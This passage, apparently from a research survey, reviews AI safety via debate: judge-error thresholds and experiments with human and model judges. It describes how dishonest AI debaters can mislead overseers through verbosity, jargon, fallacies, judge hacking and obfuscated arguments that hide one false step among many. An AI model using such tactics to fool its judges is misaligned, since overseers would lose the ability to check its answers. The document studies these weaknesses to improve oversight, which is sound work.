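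The guarantee does not require the rounds to be independent, but c must hold after every possible dialogue and for every answer the model could give. A person's average accuracy is therefore not a safe value for c. If the model can find wording that reduces the person's accuracy to 50%, the bound after five passes rises from 3.3% to about 24%. Zhang and colleagues' simulations used only language models, so they provide no estimate of c for people.

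### The threshold of judge quality

Irving and colleagues first reply to worries about biased judges with a threshold of judging ability, which they infer from the PSPACE theorem. But the theorem assumes an infallible judge, so it does not establish how many errors are tolerable.

A simple model does produce a threshold. Suppose an honest debater and a liar take turns, each has b options at every turn, and every ending favours the honest debater if the judge scores it correctly. The judge errs independently at each ending with probability p. If the liar speaks last, the chance that the liar can win after one move each is

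(1 − (1 − p)ᵇ)ᵇ.

Applying the formula repeatedly gives the liar's chance of winning longer debates. As the debate gets longer, this chance falls towards zero if the error rate p is below a critical rate and rises towards one if p is above it. The critical rate is about 38% with two options per turn, 16% with ten and 3% with a hundred. If the honest debater speaks last, the critical rate is 62% even with two options.

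These thresholds do not apply to other trees or other patterns of error. In most of Nau's trees, almost any imperfect evaluator causes pathology, however small its errors. When errors cluster after a single move, a judge who is wrong at 1% of endings can give the wrong verdict in every debate. Average accuracy alone therefore cannot show whether a judge is above the threshold.

Irving and colleagues say that developers may not need a judge who is good at every kind of question if they know which kinds the judge handles badly. A debate that ends in an honest admission of ignorance does little harm, whereas a successful lie could be disastrous.

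As of December 2026, nobody had located the threshold for people or for AI models. Elasky and colleagues test the narrower question of whether debate gives a weaker judge more accurate verdicts on questions with checkable answers. Kenton and colleagues expect that, with current models and debate rules, training will produce judge hacking unless developers restrict the debaters, for instance with word limits. They leave finding judges strong enough for freer debate to future work. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues call the cognitive and social properties of the human judgements used in training "strikingly under-examined". To locate the threshold, researchers would have to measure a judge's errors at the endings that trained debaters reach, and repeat this as the debaters improve.

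## Experiments with human judges

Researchers have tested whether people's verdicts are more accurate after a debate than without help or after listening to a single adviser, but they have not looked for that threshold.

### Debates about stories

The first results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid 14 writers to read long passages, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. The writers produced arguments of at most 500 characters for either the correct answer to a question or a wrong one, and picked up to three short extracts as evidence. The 194 judges had only 90 seconds with the passage, too little time to read it. They were least accurate with the passage alone and most accurate when they also had the extracts. Adding the arguments did not improve their accuracy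 further.

The writers worked independently, so neither could point out flaws in the other's argument. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) therefore added a round of counter-arguments. Judges still did about as well without any arguments as with them.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had more success with longer debates between people. The judges could not see the story at all, but the debaters could read and quote from it. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy with a human consultant.

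Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges were right 60% of the time without help and 88% after a debate, while model judges' accuracy rose from 48% to 76%. Debate also did better than consultancy, and more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. Stronger consultants in this experiment won more agreement from judges and so made them less accurate, according to *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025).

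In both experiments the terminal evaluation was easy. Software confirmed that each quotation came from the story, so a debater could not invent evidence. Suppose the question is who took a ring, and the dishonest debater blames a visitor. If the honest debater can quote the sentence in which the cook hides the ring in a flour jar, the judge only has to read it. The debate therefore made up for the judge's lack of access to the story, not for a lack of ability. Carro and colleagues add that model judges could gain a lot from this set-up because they could not know the answers in advance.

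### Judges who already have an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many people hold firm views. Two copies of GPT-4o argued about whether a claim was true, citing sources that the researchers supplied. The 121 claims came from a collection that experts had checked against journal articles. Of the 68 judges, half held mainstream scientific views about COVID-19 and half were sceptical of them. The judges gave an answer, questioned the debaters or a consultant over three rounds, and answered again.

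Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies. Final accuracy was about 15 percentage points higher with debate than with consultancy among mainstream judges and about 5 points higher among sceptics, though the difference among sceptics was not statistically significant. Debate's advantage also did not differ significantly between the two groups. Rahman and colleagues also used claims about climate change, but only with model judges.

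Debate also gave judges a better sense of when they were right. A standard measure of this is the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between a stated probability and the truth, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. The consultancy score is worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%.

Carro and colleagues (2026) tested debate on topics that few people know much about, such as mirror-image molecules and supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing claims, such as that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it merely funded research into them and lost interest. Neither debater had a hidden text to quote from. Each side made three arguments of up to 100 words. Participants chose between the two claims before and after reading the debate, and each read only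 one debate, so that earlier debates could not influence them. The whole project had 507 participants in five conditions.

In the main debate condition, the accuracy of 92 judges rose significantly, from 41.3% to 57.6%. The accuracy of the 80 judges who questioned a consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale. The debate group happened to start ten points lower, which left it more room to improve. Its final lead of nine points could easily be due to chance in groups this small.

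Two more groups read debates of the same kind and then discussed them. Their accuracy rose by 11 and 4 points before the discussion, though neither rise was significant on its own. Across all 324 people who read a debate and answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%. The 16-point gain in the main condition is therefore probably an overestimate.

### Who changed their minds

The pattern of changed answers is more informative than the final scores. The table shows changes as a share of all judgements in each condition.

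| Judges | Condition | Right before | Right after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% | 15.5% | 8.6% |
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream | Consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% | 15.4% | 22.9% |
| Rahman and colleagues, sceptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Rahman and colleagues, sceptical | Consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% | 19.9% | 14.9% |
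| Carro and colleagues, main condition | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 20.7% | 4.3% |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 20.0% | 22.5% |

In all three comparisons, consultancy and debate led about the same number of judges to correct a wrong answer. Debate did better because it led fewer judges to abandon a correct one.

That advantage depends on how often the consultant is wrong. In the COVID-19 experiment, judges were right 84% of the time after a consultant had argued for the truth, 37% after a consultant had argued for a falsehood, and 70% after a debate. If judges respond to consultants in the same way whatever the consultants' record, a consultant who argued for the truth more than about 70% of the time would have done better than debate. The experiment therefore supports debate more strongly as protection against an adviser who is often wrong than as a replacement for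 one who is usually right.

### Related questions, votes and model judges

Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate corrects the wider misconception behind a wrong answer. They had 89 people read a debate on one question and then answer another on the same subject. For example, someone who had read about American policy on supersonic flight then had to say whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question, before the debate, and 58.4% on the second, after it. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over, because the final score is close to that of the main condition. But 58.4% was not significantly better than guessing, and the true difference between the two conditions could be more than ten points in either direction.

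To test juries, the researchers sorted judges who had read the same debate into groups of three after the experiment, forming 72 groups. A majority vote would have been right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the judge's stated confidence gave 45.8% and 65.3%. Both rises were significant and larger than the average judge's gain of 13 points, as one would expect if some of the judges' errors were independent. After the debate, the two voting rules differed by only two groups. Discussion did not improve accuracy in the groups that talked about the debate for three to ten minutes, which scored 63.0% beforehand and 62.2% afterwards.

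Model judges reading the same debates gave mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop was not significant, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models probably knew most of the answers already, so the debates could add little.

In another test, Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief about the general subject. It gave the right answer 13.1% of the time before a debate and 8.1% after it. People who actually held such a false belief improved from 20.0% to 44.4% in the main condition. The comparison is imperfect because the model may just have been following its instruction to stay in character, although it was also told to change its mind if the arguments were good enough.

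### When the adviser is usually right

Recchia and colleagues studied people who knew that a model was usually, but not always, right. This is closer to how people use AI systems than a setting in which an adviser is wrong half the time.

One experiment had 192 participants answer questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each participant got four questions, and the model's own answer was right for three of them. Participants were right 55% of the time alone and 71% of the time after talking to the model, which is significantly below the 75% they would have scored by always accepting its answer. Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both answers, without rebuttals, before talking to it. They scored 73% after the conversation, compared with 69% for the other half, but their improvement over answering alone was not significantly larger than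 the other half's.

The two-sided arguments did help when the model was wrong, and these are the cases that matter most for oversight. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison in advance, so the result needs confirmation.

In the second experiment, people had more time and better tools. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. They read GPT-4's answer, which was again right 75% of the time, and then searched the web for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list, written by GPT-4, of points worth checking. People with the list scored 73%, and people without it scored 74%. Research made both groups more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits existing beliefs. A person who confirms three minor facts in a faulty answer may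 come to trust its conclusion more.

Ten other people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73%. Two of them beat all 106 participants in the main experiment, while two others scored below 60%. Ten people are too few to show whether people do better without the model, but the top two scores show that skilled researchers could have answered many more of the questions.

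Recchia and colleagues also offer an explanation for why, in an earlier study by Bowman and colleagues (2022), people talking to a model did better than either the people or the model alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less accurate than those who did not. This suggests that many gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. This strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't.

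None of these methods is a full debate. In the published version of their paper, Recchia and colleagues (2026) write that their null results "say little regarding the promise of scalable oversight more broadly". But in 2025 they knew of no published experiment with human judges in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy with a modern model. The studies by Rahman and Carro did not test open consultancy, because both assigned the consultant's answer.

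### Rhetorical manipulation

A judge may also respond to how a debater argues. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with detective stories. One model accused the real culprit and another an innocent suspect. The judges had not read the story, so they learned its facts from the debaters. The researchers had told the debaters not to invent anything. Each side described the case, made its accusation and gave a rebuttal.

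The researchers then rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal in one of four ways:

- Anchoring: the debater keeps returning to the facts it presented first.
- Verbosity: the debater uses more words and supporting detail than the argument needs.
- Fallacies: the debater relies on a faulty form of reasoning, such as a false dilemma.
- Jargon: the debater uses legal or forensic terms that add nothing to the argument.

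They did this for both true and false accusations, which produced 64 manipulated debates to compare with 4 plain ones. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate.

Before showing a manipulated debate to people, the researchers had six language models judge it. They kept the debate only if the rewriting had moved at least one model's verdict towards the manipulated side and none away from it. Otherwise they generated a new version. The experiment therefore measures the effect of manipulations that had already swayed at least one model, and jargon added without this screening might have less effect.

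The main test pools all four kinds. Call the side that speaks first A, and let X be 1 if A is the manipulated side, −1 if the other side is, and 0 in a plain debate. The model is

log-odds of choosing A = α + βX,

where α captures any general preference for A and β the pull of manipulation. With the fitted values, people choose A 69.3% of the time when it is the manipulated side and 52.0% when its opponent is. Half of that difference, 8.6 percentage points, is the average shift towards the manipulated side. The result is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.002), though the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9 to 14.2 points.

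When the four styles were tested separately, the estimated effects were 7.1 points for fallacies, 7.2 for jargon, 9.2 for anchoring and 11.1 for verbosity, and none was significant. Only about 75 people saw each style, a quarter of the pooled sample, which makes each estimate about twice as uncertain. An effect of 8 or 9 points is easy to detect with the full sample but not with so few people. All four estimates are in the same direction, and there is no sign that the effects differ. The data support an effect for the four styles as a group, but not for any particular one.

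Manipulation did not visibly help the first speaker, side A. People chose A in 70.8% of plain debates and in 66.9% of debates where A was the manipulated side. The whole shift in verdicts came from debates where the second speaker was the manipulated side, in which A's share fell to 49.7%. Only 72 people judged a plain debate, so chance may explain this difference between the speakers.

Only 30% of people correctly named the manipulated side afterwards. They had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Liu and colleagues suggest that noticing the manipulation may have led people to discount it. But people may also be more likely to call a side biased once they have decided against it.

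The judges' low accuracy was a bigger problem than manipulation. They identified the culprit only about 52% of the time, little better than chance. They were right in 63% of cases when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, so they sided with the first speaker about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. But each story kept the same speaking order throughout and there were only four stories, so the effect of order is hard to separate from the difficulty of the case.

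### Whether the findings conflict

Rahman, Carro and their colleagues compared people's answers before and after a debate, while Liu and colleagues compared verdicts on the same evidence argued in different styles. Debate can make people more accurate on average and still favour a wordy debater. Suppose the honest side wins 58% of plain debates, and a rhetorical trick raises the win rate of the side using it by nine percentage points. If only the dishonest side uses the trick, the honest side wins 49%. If both sides use it, the effects may cancel. Liu and colleagues measured how far a trick shifted verdicts, on average, towards the side that used it, so their result does not show that rhetoric helps liars more than it helps honest debaters.

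The experiments differ more on how accurate people are after a debate. Accuracy was 84% to 88% with verified quotations from a hidden story, 70% with cited sources on COVID-19, just under 60% with unfamiliar technical claims and about 52% with the detective stories. A quotation can settle a question about a story, but in the detective debates both sides drew on true facts and the judge had to decide which interpretation was better. This fits the idea that debate depends on ending with something the judge can assess, but the experiments also differed in their participants, debaters and questions, so the cause could be something else.

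None of these debaters had trained at length against human judges. Most were models following a prompt. Khan and colleagues' debaters used a model's ratings to help choose their most persuasive drafts. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) did train debaters, but with model judges.

Training on human verdicts could make manipulation either more or less effective. Liu and colleagues selected their debates by light trial and error, using models instead of people, and those debates still swayed people. A debater trained on thousands of human verdicts would probably find stronger tricks, but its opponent would be learning too. In the detective debates, the other side's speeches were the same as in the plain version, so nobody told the judge that the jargon was empty or the dilemma false. The experiment therefore left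 out the reply that debate relies on to defeat such tricks.

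## Experiments with model judges

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often replace the human judge with a weaker language model. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues used model judges to compare debate with its alternatives on nine tasks, making about five million calls to language models. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued without any training in debate. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

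### Missing text and missing ability

Three of the nine tasks involved an article that only the debaters could read. In the other six, any gap between the judge and the debaters was in ability. These six covered mathematics, logic, general knowledge, difficult science questions, questions that invite common misconceptions, and college-level questions with images.

Debate beat assigned consultancy on every task. When the article was hidden, judges did better after a debate than when answering directly, but no better than judges who could read the article. When nothing was hidden, debate had a small advantage over direct answering or none, even for judges that were weaker than the debaters but still reasonably capable. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) summarises the result with nothing hidden as no significant improvement over asking the weak judge directly. Khan and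 colleagues also found no advantage in a few tests without hidden text, although their model judges gained a lot from debates about hidden stories.

Extra debate turns and step-by-step reasoning by the judge made little difference to accuracy. Stronger debaters made judges more accurate, but the effect was smaller than in earlier studies. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the comparison is unfair to debate, because developers train models to answer questions and rarely to judge arguments. They suggest fine-tuning judges for this task.

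In another part of the study, the models chose which answer to argue for. A judge hearing a single consultant was as likely to accept the consultant's choice when it was wrong as when it was right. Training on such verdicts would reinforce the consultant's choices whether or not they were correct. In open debate, one debater argued for its own choice and an opponent argued for the other answer. Compared with judges who heard only a consultant, judges of these debates accepted correct choices slightly less often and rejected wrong ones much more often.

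Whether this tradeoff improves overall accuracy depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose the opponent lowers the judge's accuracy by 5 percentage points when the model has chosen correctly and raises it by 25 points when the model has chosen incorrectly. Debate then produces more correct verdicts only if the model is wrong more than one time in six.

### Mixed results in 2026

*Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) is one of several studies that have since examined where debate stops being useful. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported mostly negative results on tasks with no hidden text. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, equally well in four and better in one. In nearly every condition, judges who saw only the proposed answers did at least as well as judges who also read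 a debate.

The worst result came from a programming test in which two GPT-5-mini debaters each wrote a solution and GPT-5-nano could accept both, one or neither. The judge accepted 30% of the faulty solutions when it saw only the code, 39% after consultancy and 90% after debate. The researchers later traced this increase to faulty task descriptions and tests, not to debate itself. One task required a series with one entry for each day in a range, including the first and last. For 1 to 10 January that is ten entries, but the test required nine. Both debaters' solutions returned ten, so when the judge accepted them, the experiment recorded two false acceptances.

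Such mistakes in the tests matter most when the debaters are good. If 95 of 100 solutions are correct, and the tests reject five of those along with the five incorrect ones, then half of the rejected solutions are correct. A judge who accepts those correct solutions appears to have been fooled.

ARC-AGI is a set of visual puzzles in which a grid of colours either matches the answer or does not, so faulty tests cannot explain the results on it. With one proposer and one critic, GPT-5-nano was right 72.6% of the time after debate and 78.0% after consultancy.

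### Using debate to label answers

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had more success with stronger models and a different game. A proposer writes a solution, and a critic reads it and decides whether to agree. After a round of rebuttals, the judge labels the solution right or wrong. In training, that label would be the reward. The researchers gave up on debates between two proposers because debaters whose reward depends only on their own answers have no reason to engage with each other.

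The tasks were competitive programming, the harder puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 and olympiad mathematics. Each judge came from the same model family as its debaters. To score the judges, Elasky and colleagues used macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right solutions and recognising wrong ones. For each kind of solution,

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses),

and macro-F1 is the average of the two results. About 60.8% of the solutions by Claude Opus 4.6 were correct, so a judge who accepted all of them would be right 60.8% of the time. Its F1 would be 0.76 for right solutions and 0 for wrong ones, for an average of only 0.38.

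| Task | Debater / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and first critique | Full debate | Accuracy gain over consultancy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 | 10.8 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 | 10.9 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 | 7.6 |
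| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 | 2.5 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 | 5.0 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 | 1.5 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 | 1.3 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 | 0.6 |

The last column gives full debate's lead over consultancy, which is statistically significant in the first five rows. In the first four, judges also scored higher after a debate than with the solution alone. In the fifth, which covers mathematics, gpt-oss-20B scored 0.750 when it saw only the solution, 0.682 after the proposer's one-sided defence, and 0.746 after a debate, so debate led only because the one-sided defence had lowered the judge's score.

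A commenter on the post objected that balanced verdicts raise a judge's macro-F1. If half of the solutions are right, a judge who accepts half of them at random scores 0.50, while one who accepts 90% at random scores about 0.40. Elasky and colleagues replied that this effect accounts for about one point of debate's 14-point lead over consultancy on programming with the larger Qwen models. All five gains also remained significant on a measure that gives any random judge a score of zero.

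The same commenter argued that this was not adversarial debate, since the critic is free to agree. In future training, the researchers plan to reward whichever side wins a disagreement. When the two sides agree, neither will get a reward, and both will get a penalty if the agreed answer is wrong. The penalty would discourage shared lies only if somebody discovers that the answer is wrong.

### Verifying a critique or trusting it

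All the debaters in the programming and puzzle experiments were better at checking solutions than at writing them, yet debate helped only some of the judges. According to Elasky and colleagues, it helped where the critic was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge was with the solution alone, and the judge treated the critique as a claim to verify rather than testimony to summarise.

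One programming task was to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s, where a node's subtree is the node and everything below it. The proposer's program reported "impossible" only for totals below n, but the smallest achievable total is 2n − 1, when every other node hangs directly from the root. Without a critic, the judge reran the sample inputs and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge derived it independently and tried n = 3 and s = 3. The smallest total for three nodes is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, so the judge rejected the program for not reporting "impossible".

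In another task, the critic correctly objected that the program failed when n = 0, which was reason enough to reject it. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, drew up a table of checks in which the program handled n = 0 as a special case. The program contained no such case, but the judge accepted it.

The researchers had Claude Opus review transcripts in which the judge had reached the correct verdict, to measure how often the judge did its own checking. On programming, gpt-oss-20B did so in 82% of these verdicts after consultancy and 31% after debate. For Qwen3-4B the figures were 67% and 53%. The three more capable judges did their own checking at least 88% of the time in both formats. No person confirmed Claude Opus's labels, so the large differences between formats are more trustworthy than the exact rates.

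In the June 2026 update, the larger Qwen judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 87.5% on cases the critic had classified correctly, but 46.6% on cases the critic had got wrong. The latter were probably harder, which would account for some of the drop. Even so, Elasky and colleagues now think that much of debate's benefit comes from judges rubber-stamping a more accurate critic, although the judges were instructed to verify solutions themselves. A judge that runs its own checks can still be led by the critic in deciding what to check.

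Results with a different judge support the idea that the critic's advantage matters. When the researchers replaced the larger Qwen judge on programming with a copy of the debater, the judge's score when it saw only the solution rose from 0.661 to 0.801, while its score after a debate barely changed. Debate's lead over consultancy fell from 0.140 to 0.033. Removing the original judge's instructions to be sceptical also cut the lead, to 0.073, mostly because the judge did better in consultancy. The programming gain in the table therefore overstates what the critic contributed.

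Rebuttals rarely changed the judges' verdicts. On programming and puzzles, the three successful judges gave the same verdict with and without them in 94% to 99% of cases. A good first critique already contained the test that the judge needed to run. A solution followed by one objection is only two moves deep in the game tree, so the experiments provide little evidence about the long debates on which the complexity results depend. Rebuttals might also become more useful once debaters have trained to use them.

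### What a critic can add

Suppose a judge labels 100 solutions alone and gets 70 right, while a critic gets 85 right.

| | Judge alone is right | Judge alone is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Critic is right | 60 | 25 |
| Critic is wrong | 10 | 5 |

The judge and the critic are both right on 60 solutions. The critic can correct the judge on another 25 and mislead it on 10, so the judge alone gets 70 right, and a judge that always sides with the critic gets 85. If the judge checks the critic's reasons whenever they disagree, and the check favours the correct side 80% of the time, it gets 60 + 20 + 8 = 88 right, more than either gets alone. If the critic offers nothing the judge can check, and the judge tosses a coin at each disagreement, it gets 77 or 78 right on average.

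Now suppose the critic is no better than the judge, and each gets 70 right, but they often err on different solutions.

| | Judge alone is right | Judge alone is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Critic is right | 50 | 20 |
| Critic is wrong | 20 | 10 |

Simply trusting this critic doesn't improve accuracy, but the same 80% check now gives 50 + 16 + 16 = 82. The critic therefore doesn't have to be more accurate than the judge overall, but it must know something the judge doesn't and point to something the judge can check. Higher overall accuracy is essential only if the judge mostly copies the critic's verdict.

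Copying the critic also defeats the purpose of oversight, because the critic then in effect decides the verdict. If training rewarded the critic for getting the judge to agree, the critic could become less accurate without the judge detecting it.

Even a careful judge gains less from a critic that makes the same mistakes. If the judge and critic are both right on 65 of 100 solutions and both wrong on 25, they disagree on only ten, and a check that is right 80% of the time raises the judge's score from 70 to 73. Another commenter raised this concern about pairing models from the same family. Elasky and colleagues thought it plausible and planned to test critics from other families.

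### False acceptance and false rejection

In most settings, judges made more errors by accepting wrong solutions than by rejecting right ones. False acceptances made up at least 70% of errors in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and format on programming and puzzles. The exceptions were all four formats with Qwen3-4B as judge, and the two puzzle judges when they saw only the solution. The table shows both kinds of error on the puzzles as a share of all solutions.

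| Judge | Format | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Solution only | 13.3% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Consultancy | 18.3% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Debate | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Solution only | 16.0% | 21.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Consultancy | 27.7% | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Debate | 18.5% | 0.8% |

A proposer's explanation helped both judges recognise correct solutions they could not work out themselves. It also made wrong solutions more convincing, but the critic removed much of this effect while preserving the benefit for correct ones. On programming, adding a second independent consultant instead of a critic did not significantly improve the larger Qwen judge's score, and it lowered Qwen3-4B's.

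The two kinds of error also had different causes. In at least 89% of false acceptances on the puzzles, the judge had checked the solution against the proposer's rule instead of the puzzle's own examples. Critics usually missed errors for the same reason. When judges rejected correct solutions, they had typically made a mistake in their own reasoning. Telling a judge to work harder may therefore reduce false acceptances but increase false rejections. This would fit the experiment with the larger Qwen judge, where sceptical instructions mainly led the judge to reject correct programs.

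### From checkable tasks to open-ended ones

All these tasks have answers that a program can check. Elasky and colleagues ultimately want to supervise work that a program cannot check, such as research proposals and experimental plans. A critic might help by pointing out a hidden assumption or an alternative explanation for a result, but Elasky and colleagues have not tested this. In their 2026 paper on training, Kenton and colleagues warn that results may differ on tasks that involve value judgements or have no clear correct answer.

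The successful critiques included something definite, such as an input on which a program fails, which is enough to prove the program wrong. An objection to a research proposal is seldom as conclusive. A critic may correctly say that the sample is small, but the judge still has to decide whether a larger one would be worth the cost, which may be as hard as judging the whole proposal.

Even in mathematics, a valid objection can lead a judge to the wrong verdict. In pilot debates, Elasky and colleagues found that models often reached the correct final answer through illogical steps. If the judge is assessing only the final answer, a critic who exposes a bad step gives the judge a good reason to reject a correct answer. They suggest marking schemes that score each step separately, so that each objection concerns the step the judge is scoring.

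False objections may also be harder to expose in open-ended work. Critics wrongly rejected a correct solution in at most 1.7% of puzzle cases, but in 3.0% to 10.7% of programming cases. The researchers say this is because a judge can test a false rule against several worked examples, whereas an invented account of what a program does looks plausible to a judge that cannot run it. A judge assessing a research plan would usually have even less to test an objection against.

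The ambiguous programming tasks suggest that two debaters may disagree because they understand the assignment differently, and then neither verdict is clearly right. The researchers could rewrite those tasks until each had one reasonable reading, but doing the same for a request to propose a promising experiment would make it much less open-ended.

Carro and colleagues' model judges had mixed results, which suggests that model judges can also judge factual questions with known answers incorrectly when no short check settles them.

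## Arguments whose flaw cannot be found in time

The critics that helped judges most could point to something definite, such as an input on which a program fails. The PSPACE theorem assumes this ability because it gives both debaters unlimited computing power. Real debaters may know that an answer is wrong without knowing where the argument for it fails. In the prime-counting debate, a critic might have memorised the correct total but have no time to count the primes in either half of the range. It would know that one of the proposer's counts is false, but in every round it would have to guess which half to challenge.

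### How an obfuscated argument works

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, found that people can create this situation on purpose. They had people debate physics problems before judges who could reason well but knew little physics. Dishonest debaters at first won by dodging questions, so the researchers made the rules stricter. Each side had to break its answer into claims, the debate continued on one disputed claim, and whoever won the final round won the debate. But a dishonest debater could still often build an obfuscated argument, which contains an error that neither debater can locate at feasible cost. Such a debate goes as follows:

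1. The dishonest debater breaks a false answer into many claims that together imply it. At least one of them is false.
2. The honest debater knows that the answer is wrong, perhaps from solving the problem another way, but does not know which claim is false. It can say only that each claim has a small chance of being false.
3. The judge examines a few claims and almost always finds them correct.

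A long honest argument can look the same to the judge as one whose flaw cannot be found in time. The dishonest debater says that the argument must contain an error but that it cannot tell where, and every claim the judge examines is correct.

Checking steps at random does little to help a judge tell a sound argument from one with a single false step. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, and the judge starts out thinking it equally likely that one step is false or that none is.

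| Steps checked at random | Chance of finding the false step, if there is one | Judge's confidence that the argument is sound, if every check passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 50.3% |
| 100 | 10% | 53% |
| 500 | 50% | 67% |
| 950 | 95% | 95% |

A judge with time for 950 checks could read nearly the whole argument and would have little use for a debate. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search or if it would take many errors to overturn it. An example of the second kind is an argument for a claim supported by a large majority of a field's papers.

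Honest arguments about the physics problems were often long. The researchers wrote out less than half of two such arguments, and each already contained around 30 claims. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unrealistic.

### Splitting a claim at even odds

Barnes and Christiano also give a general method for obfuscation. The dishonest debater picks a related claim that has about a 50% chance of being true if the debater's answer is wrong, then argues that the claim is true and that it implies the answer.

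In formal logic, suppose F is false and A is a statement that is as likely to be true as false. The debater claims "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, the second claim is false because F is false, and if A is false, the first claim is false. To defend A, the debater picks another uncertain statement, B, and claims "if B, then A" and "if the previous claim is true, then A". When A is false, exactly one of these two claims is false. After ten rounds of splitting every claim, there are 1,024 claims, and each is equally likely to be the single false one.

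A debater can know that a conclusion is false without knowing which step is false, as an example with prime numbers shows. If p is an odd prime, 2ᵖ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves a remainder of 64, so 91 is not prime. The calculation does not give its factors, 7 and 13. These are easy to find, but for numbers with hundreds of digits, such tests are still quick, while finding the factors is so hard that encryption has relied on that difficulty.

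Barnes and Christiano give the example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes. The dishonest debater says the number is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above it, and chooses X so that a factor is equally likely on either side. The honest debater can prove that the number is not prime but cannot say which of the two claims is false. If it could always tell which one was false, it could keep halving the range and find a factor in about a thousand rounds.

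Barnes and Christiano do not expect this particular trick to work, because the honest debater could explain to the judge that testing for primality is much easier than factoring. The judge would then expect an opponent to find any mistake in the primality proof, but not expect anyone to find the missing factor. In physics, the honest debater may have no such explanation. An expert may distrust an approach because similar ones have gone wrong on many earlier problems, and this intuition is hard to defend step by step.

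One reader proposed a separate debate about whether an argument is suspicious in this way. Barnes and Christiano considered this the obvious next step but worried that it would run into the same difficulty. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so their work shows that obfuscation is possible in debates between people, but not how often it succeeds.

### The same problem in recursive decomposition

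In amplification, a person may split a question into subquestions that the model cannot answer, even if it could have answered the original question. For example, a model that can test whether a number is prime may be unable to tell whether the number has a factor below X. According to a comment on Barnes and Christiano's post, a tree of subquestions that reaches a wrong answer through such a split can look the same as one that reaches the right answer through a good split, unless somebody expands the whole tree.

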